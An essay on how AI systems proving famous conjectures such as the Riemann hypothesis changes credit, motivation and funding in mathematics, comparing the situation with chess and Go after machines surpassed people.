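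Graph theorists who did not want to re-prove the four-colour theorem also had plenty of other open problems to work on, and machines were unlikely to solve most of them, which is no longer true. One such problem was the cycle double cover conjecture, the conjecture that any network has a collection of closed loops that together cover every link exactly twice, provided that no single link is the only connection between two parts of the network. On an ordinary map, the boundaries of the regions are such a collection, because every stretch of border lies between exactly two regions. The conjecture also includes networks that cannot be drawn on a flat map. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in July, after people had tried for more than half a century. The mathematician Noga Alon was surprised at how short the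 proof was.

Until recently, only people could re-prove a theorem, so anyone in the 1990s who wanted a simpler four-colour proof had to write it or wait for someone else to. Luke Sernau's team used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof in five days. A mathematician starting a ten-year project like the one by Inoue and colleagues now has to consider that a machine may finish it first.

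## Credit for being first as a reason to do mathematics

The first person to prove a theorem gets nearly all the credit for it. Hardy listed ambition as one of three motives for research, and even mathematicians who don't feel ambitious need credit to get hired. A proof earns someone credit only if it can be traced to them and other people take it as a sign of their ability. AI makes both less likely, even when people can follow the proof.

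### How a theorem becomes a career

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem almost in secret for seven years before he announced a proof in June 1993. One of the referees, Nicholas Katz, then asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Anyone who filled it could have taken a large share of the credit. Wiles repaired it in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 1995. In 2016 he won the Abel Prize, worth six million Norwegian kroner.

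Ordinary theorems go through the same steps on a smaller scale. The author posts a paper, and its date establishes priority. Specialists check the result and start calling it by the author's name. Most members of a hiring committee cannot follow the proof, so they ask specialists how hard and how important it was. A favorable assessment leads to a job. A professor with a well-known theorem then attracts students, who use its methods to prove theorems of their own.

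Committees could rely on theorems because a hard one was good evidence that its author understood something new. A contest in 1535 shows why. Italian mathematicians of the time kept their methods secret and won pupils and posts by challenging one another in public. Antonio Maria Fiore set Niccolò Tartaglia thirty problems, all of which came down to equations such as x³ + 6x = 20. Anyone can check that 2 is a solution, because 8 + 12 = 20. But solving every equation of this kind takes a formula, which in this case gives

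x = ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10).

Tartaglia found the formula for solving the cubic equations shortly before the contest deadline and solved all thirty problems. People could tell from his answers that he had a formula without seeing it. If he had owned a machine that solved such equations, he could have won without knowing any algebra, and his win would have shown only that he owned the machine.

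(People now usually call it Cardano's formula, after Gerolamo Cardano, who learned it from Tartaglia under a promise of secrecy and published it in 1545. He did credit Tartaglia.)

### Bessis and the theorem economy

David Bessis, who left mathematical research more than fifteen years ago, calls this system the theorem economy. In an April 2026 essay, he uses his own career as the main example to describe its unwritten rules: "definitions are worth zero points", explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

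One mathematician never wrote up what he considers his best theorem. It came to him in Lausanne as he was preparing his last invited talk, and he added it as a remark at the bottom of the final slide. He hoped a young mathematician would turn it into a proper theory. He now thinks the remark discouraged this, because once he had claimed the result, nobody else could get credit for writing it up.

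His second-best theorem belongs to Garside theory, which grew out of the algebra of braids. The proof took a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem ought to exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he used one of its definitions as the key ingredient in a proof of the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain spaces have no holes except the kind that loops can detect. A circle has this property, but a sphere does not, because every loop on a sphere can be shrunk to a point even though the sphere is hollow.

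The *Annals* published that proof in 2015, and it permanently raised Bessis's standing. He thinks the credit should have gone to his definitions instead, and he calls the self who proved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the self who wrote them.

Giving credit to whoever solved a problem first did little harm while the solver was also the person with the new idea. Bessis compares solving a big conjecture to a "cryptographic proof" that the solver had a genuinely new idea. Others could check the solution but could not produce it without that idea, just as they could check Tartaglia's answers to cubic equations but could not find them without the secret method. AI systems can now produce solutions without giving anyone a new concept, so a solution no longer proves that its author had one.

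Bessis probably exaggerates how little credit mathematicians used to get for new concepts. Grothendieck won a Fields Medal in 1966 largely for rebuilding algebraic geometry on new definitions, and Robert Langlands won the Abel Prize in 2018 for a programme of conjectures. But mathematicians admired these ideas partly because they led to proofs, including Deligne's proof of Ramanujan's conjecture.

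Bessis has a better example of the harm that credit for being first can do. A group had been working for years on a formal version of Viazovska's sphere-packing proof when a company called Math Inc finished the job with AI, in about 200,000 lines of Lean. Somebody could still have turned that code into something people can read and reuse, but Math Inc already had the credit for being first, and he saw "no social reward left for cleaning up after them".

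Bessis also forecast in the essay that within a year an AI company would spend a few billion dollars' worth of computing on the Riemann hypothesis and produce a proof of two million lines of Lean. He called this the nuclear scenario and urged mathematicians to decide in advance what they would say if it happened. He warned that if proving theorems remained their only official currency, they could all be "demonetized" within a few years.

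*Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes how Bessis reread this passage on the eve of his 18 November talk at the École normale supérieure in Paris. By then he expected the nuclear scenario to happen, possibly as early as 2027 or 2028. He polled his followers on X, and 40 percent of the 763 who voted expected an AI proof by the end of 2027. Two days after the talk, Alpöge announced a proof more than eight times as long as the one in the scenario. The April essay had linked to a post by Alpöge as an example of the "growing defiance" of younger mathematicians, many of whom were joining AI companies.

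Bessis felt vindicated but also puzzled, worried and sad. He thinks "something huge" is over, though not mathematics itself, and he regards the fall of the theorem economy as "both a first-order disaster and a near-miracle". He opened his talk by telling the audience that the news affected everyone in the room except him. This makes him fairly disinterested, though he has some reason to welcome the end of a system that undervalued his best work.

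### Tao on goals that used to advance together

Tao cites Bessis's April essay and reaches a similar diagnosis. He lists several goals of mathematical research, including solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training students and creating things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique, and a community then grew around it, taught it to students, wrote textbooks about it and found applications. Mathematicians could therefore treat solved problems as a rough measure of progress on their other goals.

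Tao expects this to fail because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. If we counted only famous problems solved, October 2026 would be one of the best months in the history of mathematics, although hardly anyone understood the proofs OpenAI released that month.

He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this trouble. Generative AI optimizes for answers that look satisfactory, so it is good at finding the gap between a measure and what people wanted to measure. AI companies also have a financial reason to pursue achievements they can advertise. The first reason is weaker for formal proofs, because a proof assistant rejects an argument that merely looks right. But a valid proof can still count fully as a solved problem without advancing any of the other goals.

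Tao arrives at his five stages, which run from finding a proof to giving it a place in the textbooks, by starting with a simple goal and adding a requirement each time it fails. If the goal is only to solve as many problems as possible, for instance, people will produce a lot of wrong solutions, so someone has to check them. (Every mathematician with a public email address, he says, gets a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.)

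Tao says that only the first of these stages was ever an explicit goal, and it also earns the credit. Editors and referees volunteer, "largely without credit", he writes, and colleagues consider their work less prestigious than proving theorems. Journals, prizes and hiring rules all date from a time when proofs were scarce. He wants the profession to care less about who was first and more about refereeing, explaining and rewriting.

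Tao's rule that authors should not publish a result unless they can give an expert-level talk on it would be a step in that direction. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer had verified it. Under this rule Alpöge could not yet publish the Riemann proof, since he admits he has not mastered large parts of it. The code could still be public, so the rule need not keep the theorem from anyone. But it would leave a good deal of credit for the first person who could explain the proof.

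### What has happened to the motive

Some people have already given up on being first. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September that he no longer expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". People can still get credit for a theorem they weren't needed to prove, but it is hard to build a reputation on theorems that a company's AI could have produced on request.

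In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that OpenAI's October release, three weeks later, included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving problems that nobody expects computers to solve efficiently.

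Moshkovitz began reading the paper that night. She texted Aaronson that it was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and she used an AI system to piece together claims from across the text. She also suspected there might be a proof based on a more natural construction. So not being first did not stop her from wanting to understand the answer, at least that evening. It is too early to tell whether she or anyone else would spend a career on another such problem.

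A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thinks this position is indefensible. He argues that anyone may try to solve an open problem, and that the group gave no reason why holding back would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers.

The effect on students may be larger, because the hope of credit can shape a person's work decades in advance. In the announcement of the Riemann proof, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge writes that as a student he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later. He doesn't say whether he wanted the fame or the answer, but the plan led him to try to learn every tool that might apply. He writes that with the proof he has lost "a principal guiding light", though he also sees it as the dawn of something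 far greater.

Credit for asking a question has survived better so far. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture which implies that, for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers have no enormous advantage on most inputs, at least if we count only how many times they look at the input. AI proved it in November. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson tells readers that he was right and that they should listen to him more. The conjecture is still named after him. But conjectures usually become famous because people fail to prove them, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem, so one that AI proved the same day would probably be forgotten.

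### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In the summer of 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge were using AI to study Euler's equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They started from the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown that a fluid can blow up under a rough outside force. By August they had a proof for smooth forces, and they planned to make it readable before publishing it.

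On 1 September people at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company was also seeing a new model's performance jump, and it set the model to work on all the open prize problems. The agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September. OpenAI then contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, expecting that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned that their result was about Euler's equations. Buckmaster and Alpöge published on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September.

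Both sides agree that the rumour came first, but they disagree about what OpenAI took from it. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that the company learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It initially added that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* also reports the company's statement that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster has said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

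They also disagreed about whose names should go on the papers. Buckmaster says that OpenAI proposed that he write up its Navier–Stokes result alone, and that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says that when they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, he remarked that it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, a competitor.

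Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, who perhaps have the best claim to the underlying strategy, were not on the calls. The European Mathematical Society pointed out in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that OpenAI's solution follows an approach closely related to one the three had suggested, and OpenAI cites their papers. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI has recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on their version of the Euler problem, and does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize for Navier–Stokes.

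People evidently still care a lot about being first, even when AI did much of the work. But the race made the mathematics harder to read. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the pair's papers, one of which he called "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure for the rush. A mathematician who spends a month on a clear explanation risks losing the credit to a competitor who can finish in four days.

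Companies can also finish so close together that priority means almost nothing. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require, and OpenAI released its own later that day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson notes that the techniques look similar, though Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger. Anthropic's lead of a few hours is no evidence that anyone there understood the problem better.

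### Whose name goes on a proof

Three months before the Navier–Stokes dispute, a group of mathematicians, historians and philosophers tried to settle who should get credit for work done with AI. Their *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) has more than 2,600 signatures and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It holds that named people take credit for a result in return for answering for its correctness. It warns that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and it calls on authors to disclose their tools, try to trace their sources and accept responsibility for every error. It insists that credit should "continue to belong to humans".

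Not all the companies have complied. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI signs its papers with the company's name and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Gowers disagrees with the principle in at least one case. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used some difficult mathematics that people had developed, but Gowers thinks nobody should get credit for the solution itself.

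David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta that an author used to be someone who had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it, would be embarrassed by a mistake and deserved to be judged on the result. He said a language model cannot fill all of these roles. Someone who prompts one may not be able to either.

The Leiden principle is better at assigning responsibility than at motivating people. A person can promise to answer for a proof they did not find. But if the credit belongs to what the declaration calls "collective human labor", thousands of people share it, and none of them gains much by working harder. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, adds that even this share will shrink. Papers cite the results they use directly and rarely the work behind them, so human work will drop out of the references as AI proofs build on other AI proofs.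 Older human work has always dropped out this way, but until now newer human work has replaced it.

### Whether explanation can earn the credit instead

Mathematicians could decide to honour something other than being first. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that they should do so without embarrassment. If someone invented alchemy and gold lost its value the same day, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. Theorems matter because people value them, so people may revise how much they value a proof when proofs become easy to produce.

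There is demand for explanations. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. More than 7,000 people signed the Fields medallists' declaration on understanding within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts. But signing takes little effort, and a real change would show up in whom departments hire. So far the profession has paid little for explanation. The American Mathematical Society has given a prize for exposition for decades, but it is worth $5,000, less than a hundredth of the Abel Prize.

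A paper published in November by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song may be an early sign of change. It gives a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The three state that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Aaronson quotes them, and that they verified, simplified and clarified the result. They will presumably get some credit because their names are on the paper. Their colleagues may be rewarding the explanation, or may just be used to crediting whoever signs. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, makes this distinction easier to see because, Quanta reports, contributors have to disclose how much of a paper they understand and how much of it AI wrote.

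AI may take over explanation too. Eight days after the Riemann announcement, the Yale biologist Casey Dunn posted *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive guide whose byline reads "Fable 5.2 at the behest of Casey W. Dunn". It starts from a sum readers could do by hand and builds up to the hypothesis. Explaining what the hypothesis means is far easier than explaining why it is true, and no one has yet explained the hardest part of the proof well. But if AI systems learn to do that too, a clear explanation will be no better evidence of its author's understanding than a proof is now.

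A live talk is harder to fake because the audience can ask questions the speaker did not prepare for, which is a good reason to like Tao's rule. A speaker who had learned everything from an AI system would still pass, and would deserve to, because the purpose is to find out whether they understand the result.

Credit for understanding cannot work like credit for being first. The date of a proof shows who should get credit for it, but understanding comes gradually, many people can have it, and nobody can record who reached it first. Someone who explains a theorem well could earn a reputation like a good teacher's. That might be enough for a satisfying career, but it would not have given the young Alpöge the same reason to spend decades preparing for a single problem.

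## Doing mathematics for its own enjoyment, and the example of chess and Go

People who do mathematics because they enjoy it do not need to be the first to prove a result or to impress a hiring committee. In 2005 the French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest, and hundreds of people a year still climb it on foot. People might likewise do mathematics for enjoyment, whatever machines can do.

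Aougab thinks people would still pursue mathematics. He argues that it developed alongside dance and music because people liked doing it, so a future in which machines do all the mathematics is no more possible than one in which they do all the dancing.

Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) is the transcript of a panel in Philadelphia at which the mathematician Steven Strogatz put a harder version of the question. He asked the panel to assume that AI will solve problems, pose questions and explain mathematics better than any person. Would it still be fun? Akshay Venkatesh answered that at graduate school he met people he thought he would never match, and was happy to spend his life on the subject anyway. (He later won a Fields Medal, so he isn't the best example of someone content to be outclassed.)

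Another panellist, Alex Kontorovich, tells his students that a forklift is good for loading a truck but bad for lifting weights at the gym. Strogatz disliked the suggestion that mathematics is mainly exercise. People may play soccer to strengthen their legs, he said, but they also play because it is a beautiful game. An unreadable proof offers very little to someone who enjoys the ideas in mathematics, though it doesn't stop anyone from enjoying the effort.

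### Suits's Utopia

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there by hand, but accepts the rules forbidding this because there would be no golf without them.

The book's hero, the Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, then imagines a Utopia in which machines satisfy every material need on telepathic command and scientists have nothing left to discover. Most of what people do now is a means to an end, and in Utopia they could have the end at once. As Vossen (2020) retells the argument in *Envisioning Utopia*, the bored inhabitants have no choice but to turn to games. The Grasshopper concludes that playing games is central to the ideal of human existence.

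The Grasshopper says that two inhabitants who seem to be counterexamples, John Striver and William Seeker, are playing games. Striver wants to build houses, though he could have one by wishing for it. Seeker wants to do science, though he could get his answer from the computers. Both refuse the easy way in order to have something to do. Seeker is like someone who does a crossword without looking at the solution.

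Seeker might find this depressing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who introduced a later edition of the book, thinks that achieving something difficult is good in itself, but better if the goal is also worth achieving. By that standard, finding a proof for the first time is worth more than finding it again for fun. Even the Grasshopper has doubts, and at the end he has a vision in which the Utopians decide that a life of games is not worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that old scientific problems need solving again, and then they ban the computers.

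In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell calls the book's conclusion "quixotic". *Utopia and the meaning of life* (2019) treats that conclusion as practical advice to look for challenges worth overcoming for their own sake.

Unlike Seeker, who can look up a full answer, mathematicians can learn from the Riemann proof only that the hypothesis is true. Anyone who wants to know why the primes behave as they do therefore faces a real obstacle, not one they create by refusing an easy way to find out. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the code probably contains new links between branches of mathematics, but that nobody knows where they are. Looking for them is exploration in the ordinary sense.

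Mathematics would become a game in Suits's sense only if machines could also explain their proofs well. Some mathematicians would not mind such machines. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) that a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would hurt his ego, but he would "very happily learn" the proof if the model could explain it.

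### Chess since Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the champion, lost a match to a program running on an ordinary PC. A free program on a phone can now beat anyone.

Chess has boomed since then. Chess.com, which opened in 2007, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. More than ten million members used it on one day in January 2023. Many of the accounts are idle, and there is no similar count from before 1997. The growth also had causes unrelated to chess programs, including the pandemic, popular streamers and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. So the figures are good evidence that a game can thrive after machines master it, but not that the machines contributed to its growth.

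Chess engines have probably helped the audience. Broadcasts now show a bar beside the board with an engine's estimate of who is winning, so a weak player can follow a grandmaster's game and see a blunder as soon as it happens. A proof assistant does much less for a spectator, since it can confirm that every step is valid but can't point out which step is clever.

Most competitions also ban help from computers. Organisers search competitors for phones, and websites close the accounts of people who consult an engine. Allowing computer help can lead to more draws. In correspondence chess, where players take days over each move, the international federation allows engines, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

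### Lee Sedol and the Go players who carried on

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched. Lee first reacted by saying, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more", in an interview quoted in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023).

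Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, at thirty-six. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated", and he later said that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with the Korean Go association over money it deducted from players' winnings. But his enjoyment clearly depended partly on the chance of being the best, and people who never had that chance have less to lose when AI surpasses human players.

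AlphaGo's effect on the number of amateurs is hard to tell. According to surveys by the Japan Productivity Center, Japan had more than ten million Go players in the early 1980s, about 2.5 million in 2015 and under two million a few years later. Most of that decline came before the match, so AlphaGo didn't cause it. The huge audience for the match doesn't seem to have reversed the decline.

The Go professionals who kept playing got better. Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for sixty-six years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

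Players also became more adventurous, making novel moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. Before AI, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, both kinds improved, and the gap shrank to about 0.09.

Memorising KataGo's moves would not fully explain this improvement. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from the one KataGo would have played, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of games had departed from every known sequence by move 21. The professionals also played better immediately after an opponent made a move that KataGo would not have played.

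The timing makes AI the likely cause, but Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to it. They also measured how well the players performed, not how much they enjoyed the game, and the players made their living from it. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can keep learning after a machine overtakes them than that they will want to.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

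Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program that cannot explain its ideas in words. As AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers along the line of play AlphaZero chose with those along worse lines, and called each pattern that distinguished the two a concept. They kept a concept only if it helped another AI system choose better moves and fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

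They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence around Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was.

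| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters went from solving 25 percent of the puzzles to solving 47 percent, where solving a puzzle meant choosing the same move as AlphaZero. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, worse on two and the same on three. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Four people is a tiny sample, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange moves.

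Still, the players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and they seem to have learned some of them from examples alone. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to enjoy a machine's mathematics. But a reader of the Riemann proof has to find its ideas before enjoying them, whereas a grandmaster can test a surprising move by playing on for a few minutes, and Schut and colleagues could supply several puzzles on the same idea.

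### Where the comparison with games fails

An unbeatable chess program doesn't affect a game between two people. But mathematicians try to solve open problems, and once a machine has solved one, no mathematician can be the first to solve it, even one who never looks at the machine's solution.

Chess also doesn't need anything new to be enjoyable. Its rules have hardly changed in five hundred years, and two beginners can enjoy a game that an expert would learn nothing from. Mathematical research has to produce new knowledge, so re-proving a theorem by the known method doesn't count as research, however enjoyable it is.

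Competitions are the part of mathematics most like chess. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, high-school students compete against one another on problems whose answers the organisers already know. Kontorovich says he can now get a perfect score by pushing a button. More than 600 students still entered in 2025, a year after an AI system first reached silver-medal standard. Competitions can survive as chess did, by excluding machines, but they add very little to mathematics.

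Professional players also have spectators. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician who moved to OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that a colleague expected mathematicians to become like pianists, who "don't play their own compositions, but people still come to hear them". But pianists can attract an audience more easily, because people can love a Chopin nocturne without knowing any music theory, whereas most proofs mean nothing to them without years of training.

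### Hats and pentagons

Some people already do original mathematics without training or pay. In November 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire who liked playing with shapes, found one that puzzled him. It looks a bit like a hat and is made of eight neighbouring kites from a honeycomb in which lines from the centre of each hexagon to the midpoints of its sides divide it into six kites. Smith cut copies out of card and found that they fitted together without gaps, but he couldn't find a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had been looking for decades for a single shape that covers the plane but can never do so in a repeating pattern.

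Smith wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo. They brought in the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss and Joseph Myers, a software developer with a doctorate in combinatorics. The four announced a proof in March 2023.

One of their arguments that the pattern never repeats is surprisingly short in outline. The hat has sides of two main lengths. If you shrink all the sides of one length to nothing, the hats in a tiling turn into chevrons, each made of four equilateral triangles. If you shrink the others instead, they turn into shapes made of eight. If the original tiling repeated, both new tilings would too, and the four showed that the grid of repeats in one would have to be an exact enlargement of the grid in the other, with twice the area. But on a grid of equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, the square of the distance between two corners has the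 form a² + ab + b², where a and b are whole numbers. The possible values start 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 12, 13, and no possible value is double another. So the enlargement is impossible, and the tiling cannot repeat. A separate argument shows that hats do cover the plane.

In the 1970s Marjorie Rice, a Californian mother of five with no mathematical education beyond high school, discovered four kinds of convex pentagon that can tile the plane. She had read in Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* that a reader had found a new kind, although an expert had believed the list of eight to be complete. Rice invented her own notation, drew pentagons at her kitchen counter and had found all four of hers by 1977. The mathematician Doris Schattschneider checked her work and publicized it. In 2015 three researchers found the fifteenth kind with a computer, and in 2017 Michaël Rao used a computer search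 to prove that there are no more.

Rice and Smith both worked for enjoyment on problems they could explore with paper and scissors. Each made a discovery, but the proof about Smith's hat tile needed people with much more training. Rice also started because she had read that the list of pentagons that tile the plane was incomplete. Someone who takes up the problem today can rediscover all fifteen kinds but can't find a sixteenth, and we don't know whether rediscovery would have been enough to interest Rice.

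Amateurs can also contribute to larger projects. In 2024 Terence Tao started one about magmas, which are sets with a rule ∘ that combines any two members to give a member of the set. He listed 4,694 laws the rule might obey and asked which laws imply which others, about 22 million questions. For example, if x ∘ y = x for every x and y, then x ∘ x = x, because y can be the same as x. But the first law doesn't imply that x ∘ y = y ∘ x, since the left side is x and the right side is y. According to Quanta Magazine, more than fifty people, many of them amateurs, settled nearly all of the questions within a couple of months, some by hand and some with AI.

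The participants used Lean, so they could rely on a proof without knowing anything about its author. Formal proof helps amateurs in this way, because they have always struggled to get experts to read their work. But a machine could now do much of what those volunteers did, and a hobbyist who wants to find something new has to accept that a machine may find it first.

### Whether AI help makes a task less enjoyable

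Mathematicians could keep finding new results by using AI themselves, but they might enjoy the work less. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested this for creative writing. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without help and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. They randomly assigned the students to one of three ways of working. One group could only approve or reject what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Another came up with the idea and outline and left the writing to the AI. The third worked with the AI throughout.

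The students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied on the second day than the other two groups. They reported having less flexibility, with their rating falling from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, a small to medium effect (0.39 standard deviations). They also expressed less pride in their stories, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

The evidence is weaker than it may sound, because when Hosanagar and Ahn compared the change in flexibility across the groups, they could not rule out chance. Everyone also wrote without AI first, so boredom or practice could have affected the second day's ratings. Some students disliked the stories because they found them generic and flat. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to last as AI improves, because people want to make creative choices for themselves. That is plausible, but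 people may be more satisfied with a correct AI proof of a famous conjecture than with a dull AI story.

By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which university students became more motivated when they had AI help. These results may be compatible with the story experiment. The unhappiest students there had almost nothing to do, while a tutor who gets you past an obstacle still leaves you with work to do. If so, mathematicians who ask an AI system for hints could enjoy their work more than before, while those who only prompt it and check the output could enjoy it less.

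None of these experiments involved people working alone, for pleasure, knowing that a machine could do the same work in seconds. Millions of chess players evidently enjoy doing this.

### How far enjoyment can take someone

Enjoyment can clearly keep people doing puzzles, entering competitions and learning mathematics, and it can also lead them to rediscover known results. The physicist Janna Levin, who co-hosted the Philadelphia panel, once worked out a black-hole solution to Einstein's equations even though she could have looked it up, and called it "a great moment in my life". Ravi Vakil compared this pleasure to that of being the first person to see a lake on an island that a drone has already flown over.

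Digesting the Riemann proof is much harder, because it takes people who already know a great deal of number theory. Some of them would probably do it unpaid. Yitang Zhang finished his doctorate in 1991, couldn't find a research post and worked for a time in a Subway restaurant. He kept doing research for two decades with hardly any recognition, until in 2013 he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. But he already had a doctorate, and for the last fourteen of those years he was paid to teach at the University of New Hampshire.

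A new chess player can have an exciting game against another beginner on the first evening, but an eighteen-year-old starting out in mathematics may need ten years to reach the point where the Riemann proof makes any sense. Much of that time can be enjoyable, since there is plenty of beautiful mathematics to learn on the way, but the student still needs an income. Aougab is sure that people will always do mathematics, but he thinks professional-level expertise could become virtually impossible to acquire. He would mind the end of mathematics as a career less if something like a universal basic income gave people the time to study.

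People sometimes train for ten years with no career in mind. Many doctors and engineers play the piano well because they had lessons throughout childhood. Their parents paid for those lessons, and their teachers had usually trained for much longer, hoping to make a living from music.

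## Who would pay for human mathematicians and train new ones

Most research mathematicians are paid for work other than proving theorems, usually teaching. If machines found all the proofs, much of that money would still be available, but universities might stop spending it on people who do research.

### Teaching

More than 20,000 people teach mathematics full time at four-year colleges and universities in the United States. If they earn an average of about $90,000, their salaries total about $1.8 billion a year. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of pure mathematics, spends about $240 million a year through its mathematics division. The comparison is rough, and many of these teachers do little research, but teaching is clearly the bigger source of money. A professor at a research university typically teaches a few courses a year and spends a good part of the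 week on research, so the students and taxpayers who pay for the teaching also pay for the research.

In England, a home student pays £9,790 for the 2026–27 academic year. A mathematics department with 200 students in each of three years therefore earns its university almost £5.9 million in fees.

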